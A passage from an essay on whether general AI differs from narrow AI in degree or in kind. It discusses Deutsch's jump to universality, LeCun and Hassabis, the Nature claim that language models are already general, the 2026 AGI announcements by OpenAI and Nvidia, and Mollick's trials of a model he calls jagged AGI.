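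Beth passes the explanation test because she can work out a new route herself, while Alice needs someone to give her directions. So an essay that argues that the difference is one of degree contains a good example of a difference in kind. The two ideas are compatible because most learners combine the two kinds of knowledge. Someone might know the town centre as a map and the suburbs as a few memorised routes, and the share of trips they could work out themselves is a matter of degree.

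#### Are people general?

Yann LeCun goes further and denies that even people are general. In the podcast interview that started his argument with Demis Hassabis in December 2025, he said the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. The Decoder reports that one of his examples was chess. Playing it well requires exploring a tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory to explore much of it.

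One of Hassabis's two replies was that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can carry out any computation with the right program. Hassabis concluded that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

His other reply was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. I think this is the stronger reply, because nobody had listed these achievements as tasks beforehand. However, no individual could design a 747; it took thousands of engineers, most of them specialists, who relied on centuries of written knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that people fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in machines of their own design. Such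 feats are direct evidence that human societies are general, and societies are composite systems. The evidence that single brains are general is less direct but still good, since the engineers were born with much the same brains as farmers and musicians and learned their specialities later.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that neither an ordinary educated person nor humanity as a whole is general. A person has a wide range of skills, but only those that mattered for survival or build on them. Humanity can specialise in many things, but in their view only within limits set by evolution. They propose a different goal for AI, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

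They expect specialisation to win because training on unrelated tasks can cause negative transfer, and because planning across arbitrary environments quickly takes too much computation. They argue that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They also point out that some broad models already send each query to specialised parts of the network. If those parts were narrow systems, a broad model would fail the explanation test, since its breadth would come from a collection of specialists. But these parts, known as experts, don't divide the work by task. In Drexler's example of a translation network, no expert could translate a sentence alone.

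The proposed goal is also more general than its name suggests. A system that could learn any task people can do would easily meet the definition that AGI's founders used, which was about learning rather than existing skills. Part of the disagreement is therefore about wording. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but reply that wording matters when it sets the goal for a field. Their measure, the speed of learning, ranks systems by adaptability without dividing them into categories. There could still be a difference in kind between systems that can learn and systems that can't.

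### The jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known argument for a difference in kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes several inventions that improved step by step and then suddenly became able to do everything in their domain, which he calls the jump to universality. One of his examples is written numbers. The largest standard Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing ten million without a new symbol takes 10,000 Ms. The Indian system that most of the world now uses needs eight digits. Its ten symbols and one rule about position are enough to write every whole number.

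This change passes all three tests. A finite set of symbols that each stand for a fixed amount cannot express every number in a reasonable space. The range of numbers people could practically write grew enormously in one step, without a long series of extra symbols. And a rule now gives the numeral for any new number, whereas the Romans needed someone to invent a new symbol.

Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump. He calls them universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything anyone could understand. On this view, nothing can be partly a universal explainer, and an artificial one would differ from a person only in speed and memory. To build one, a developer would have to discover how people create explanations and give a program that ability, since adding more narrow skills would not produce it.

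Computers are the usual model for this argument. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. But nearly every ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, including the one that runs the cabinet of board-game programs. Universal hardware therefore can't be the difference between broad and narrow AI. The cabinet's computer could run a program for a new game, but somebody would have to write it. Hassabis and Deutsch need a system that can produce the right program for itself, and the existence of universal computers doesn't show that any brain or AI model can do this for every task.

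In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes responding in time, the slower machine may be much less intelligent. He also suggests that the intelligence may lie in the description the universal machine follows rather than in the universal machine itself.

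#### Limited time and memory

The analogy is weaker when time and memory are limited. A short program can find the best move in any chess position by following every possible game to its end. A laptop running it can play perfect chess in Turing's sense, but its first move would take longer than a human lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point in reply to Hassabis. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but they argue that even if so, what a brain could do with unlimited resources reveals little about what people can do.

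Limits also change the numerals example. On a line with room for 20 characters, Roman numerals can represent every number up to 9,887 and Indian numerals every number below 10²⁰, so neither system is unlimited. They still differ in explanation, because the Indian numerals follow from a rule about position. Deutsch could correctly answer that people add to their memory with paper and computers, but those are limited too. With finite resources, then, universality is a good reason to expect a difference on the explanation test and a much weaker reason to expect one on the other two.

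### Systems that extend their own range

A more modest argument for a difference in kind doesn't require universality. If a system can learn new tasks, no fixed list describes what it can do, because it may later learn something that isn't on the list. Blaise Agüera y Arcas made a similar point about language models when he suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since some who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. It may be true of language models, whose linguistic and reasoning abilities don't separate cleanly. But a model can be given an open-ended range of requests without being able to fulfil them all, as when someone asks it to do the laundry.

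On the property test, a self-extending system clearly has something the cabinet lacks, but it's less clear that every collection lacks it. In comprehensive AI services, one layer of services builds new ones, so the collection has no fixed list of tasks either. One could reply that a service able to build a system for almost any task isn't really narrow. I find this convincing, but it means that the special property is the ability to extend one's range, which both a single system and a collection can have.

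This argument clearly passes the explanation test, since the system does its own learning. The jump test is harder. Suppose a system starts with 100 skills, and each skill it has or gains brings an average of *R* new ones within reach. If *R* is below 1, the system ends up with 100/(1 − *R*) skills:

| New skills per skill (*R*) | Final number of skills | Skills after 12 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|
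| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 746 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1,225 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 1,381 |

If each round of learning adds 0.99 times as much to a system's range as the round before, raising that figure to 1.01 turns a limited range into an unlimited one. This resembles Deutsch's "jump to universality", and it could happen even if the system's design changed only gradually. But if each round takes a month, the better system is only about 13% ahead after a year, so an outside tester would probably miss the jump or mistake it for ordinary progress.

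Existing results don't settle whether a jump has occurred. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the models differed in many ways, and OpenAI hasn't published how many kinds of task it trained each one on. To test for a jump, researchers would need a series of models that differed only in the breadth of their training.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They see "no sharp break between the narrow and the general", because every system is narrow in some ways. People plan well on the Earth's surface, for example, but almost none of their plans would work in the deep sea or interstellar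 space.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and fail at another that people find trivial, even within the same subject. In one of their examples, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing real about the objects, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

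They infer from this that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor an impressive result on another, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has general intelligence. IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in people but not in machines.

This is good advice about single results, but failures are still useful evidence when a tester collects them fairly. If a critic tries a thousand questions and publishes the one that a model got wrong, we learn very little. If the model fails 30 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a stated set, we can be fairly confident that it fails between about 20% and 40% of that set. The cause of a failure also matters. A model that miscounts coffee mugs because it sees poorly will probably struggle with many other pictures.

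Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the kind of break the jump test looks for, but their evidence doesn't rule one out. They show that no single scale ranks all minds fairly, but a jump could still occur on one measure, such as success on unfamiliar games. Their point about strange mechanisms doesn't settle the explanation test either. It concerns how machines differ from people, while the test compares narrow systems with broad ones, and a narrow image classifier can be as strange as a language model.

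### The claim that AI is already general

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They accept that generality is a continuum, and Daily Nous quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They think we can still recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

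Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues require a general system to have both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. It doesn't need to be perfect, master every task or work the way a brain does. They arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle one requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

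None of this depends on the three tests. The essay places language models on a continuum, in a useful category next to people and far from calculators. It would fail the jump test by its own account, and it deliberately sets aside how models acquire their abilities. When critics object that children learn from far fewer examples than models, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but it leaves out the speed of learning, which Chollet and Goldfeder both consider central.

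#### Objections to the essay

Several readers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Will Conner, who says he is no expert, proposes a different standard, that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. By that standard, language models fall short because they lack agency. Chen and colleagues had answered that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. Conner thinks this just restates their position.

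He is right that the comparison proves little, since we would first need to establish that the oracle is intelligent. But his own standard combines the ability to learn tasks with the ability to choose them. A system that learns whatever task a person sets it passes the explanation test, even if it never chooses a task for itself. And the claim that language models can't form goals in new situations looks weaker than it did in February. In the ARC-AGI-3 games nobody tells the player how to win, and the best models of late 2026 work it out almost every time. A person still has to start the game, so this is evidence that models can form goals within a task, not that they can act fully independently.

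Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its answers. A large enough look-up table could reply suitably to anything a person typed, and nobody would call it intelligent. But a table of replies to every possible 100-word message, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real system is a complete table, so a much smaller system that can handle messages nobody has sent before must work out at least some of its answers. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be small, as language models are, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the essay disputes.

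Other critics find a shift in the essay's definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a person can. An ape presumably has some general intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, but it would fail that definition completely. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that Chen and colleagues call requiring control of a body a human-centred bias, although their own starting definition is based on human abilities.

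### Announcing AGI without a test

The companies that announced AGI in September 2026 gave less detail than the essay. At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked if this was an official announcement, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

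The contract was an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which declaring AGI would have had legal consequences. While it applied, the two companies had a practical reason to agree on a threshold, as the European Commission did. Without the contract, no one had to check Brockman's claim that the present is "the AGI era".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on September 6 that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 on the way. Those figures measure the investment, not what the model can do. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he dismissed the idea of AGI as a milestone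 and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. General intelligence for certain tasks is close to a contradiction, unless it means only that the system is as good as a person at those tasks, which would be a claim about capability.

These statements don't meet any of the three tests or give a position on a scale. Astra may still be very general. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel is an expert, so the comparison is demanding, but it doesn't amount to a test.

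### Jagged AGI

Mollick is more careful, calling Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a phrase he had used since at least April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him applying it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which he considered superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know when to trust them. By November 2026 he thought the unevenness was no longer mainly about simple errors and had become harder to describe.

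In one example, Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the launch, so the test covered planning the business but not running it. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success.

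Mollick's verdict that Fable is "almost" AGI makes sense only if generality comes in degrees. His comparison with human experts doesn't address the property test or the jump test, but his trials offer some evidence on the explanation test. He had a small keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and asked Fable to turn it into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to change the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. It had surely seen similar devices and games in training, but no one had built a specialist for that keyboard.

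In another trial, Fable recreated a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched and built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was dull, the second was childish, and some readings of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Fable corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. A good part of the course's success therefore came from his feedback, whereas the keyboard's success came almost entirely from the model.
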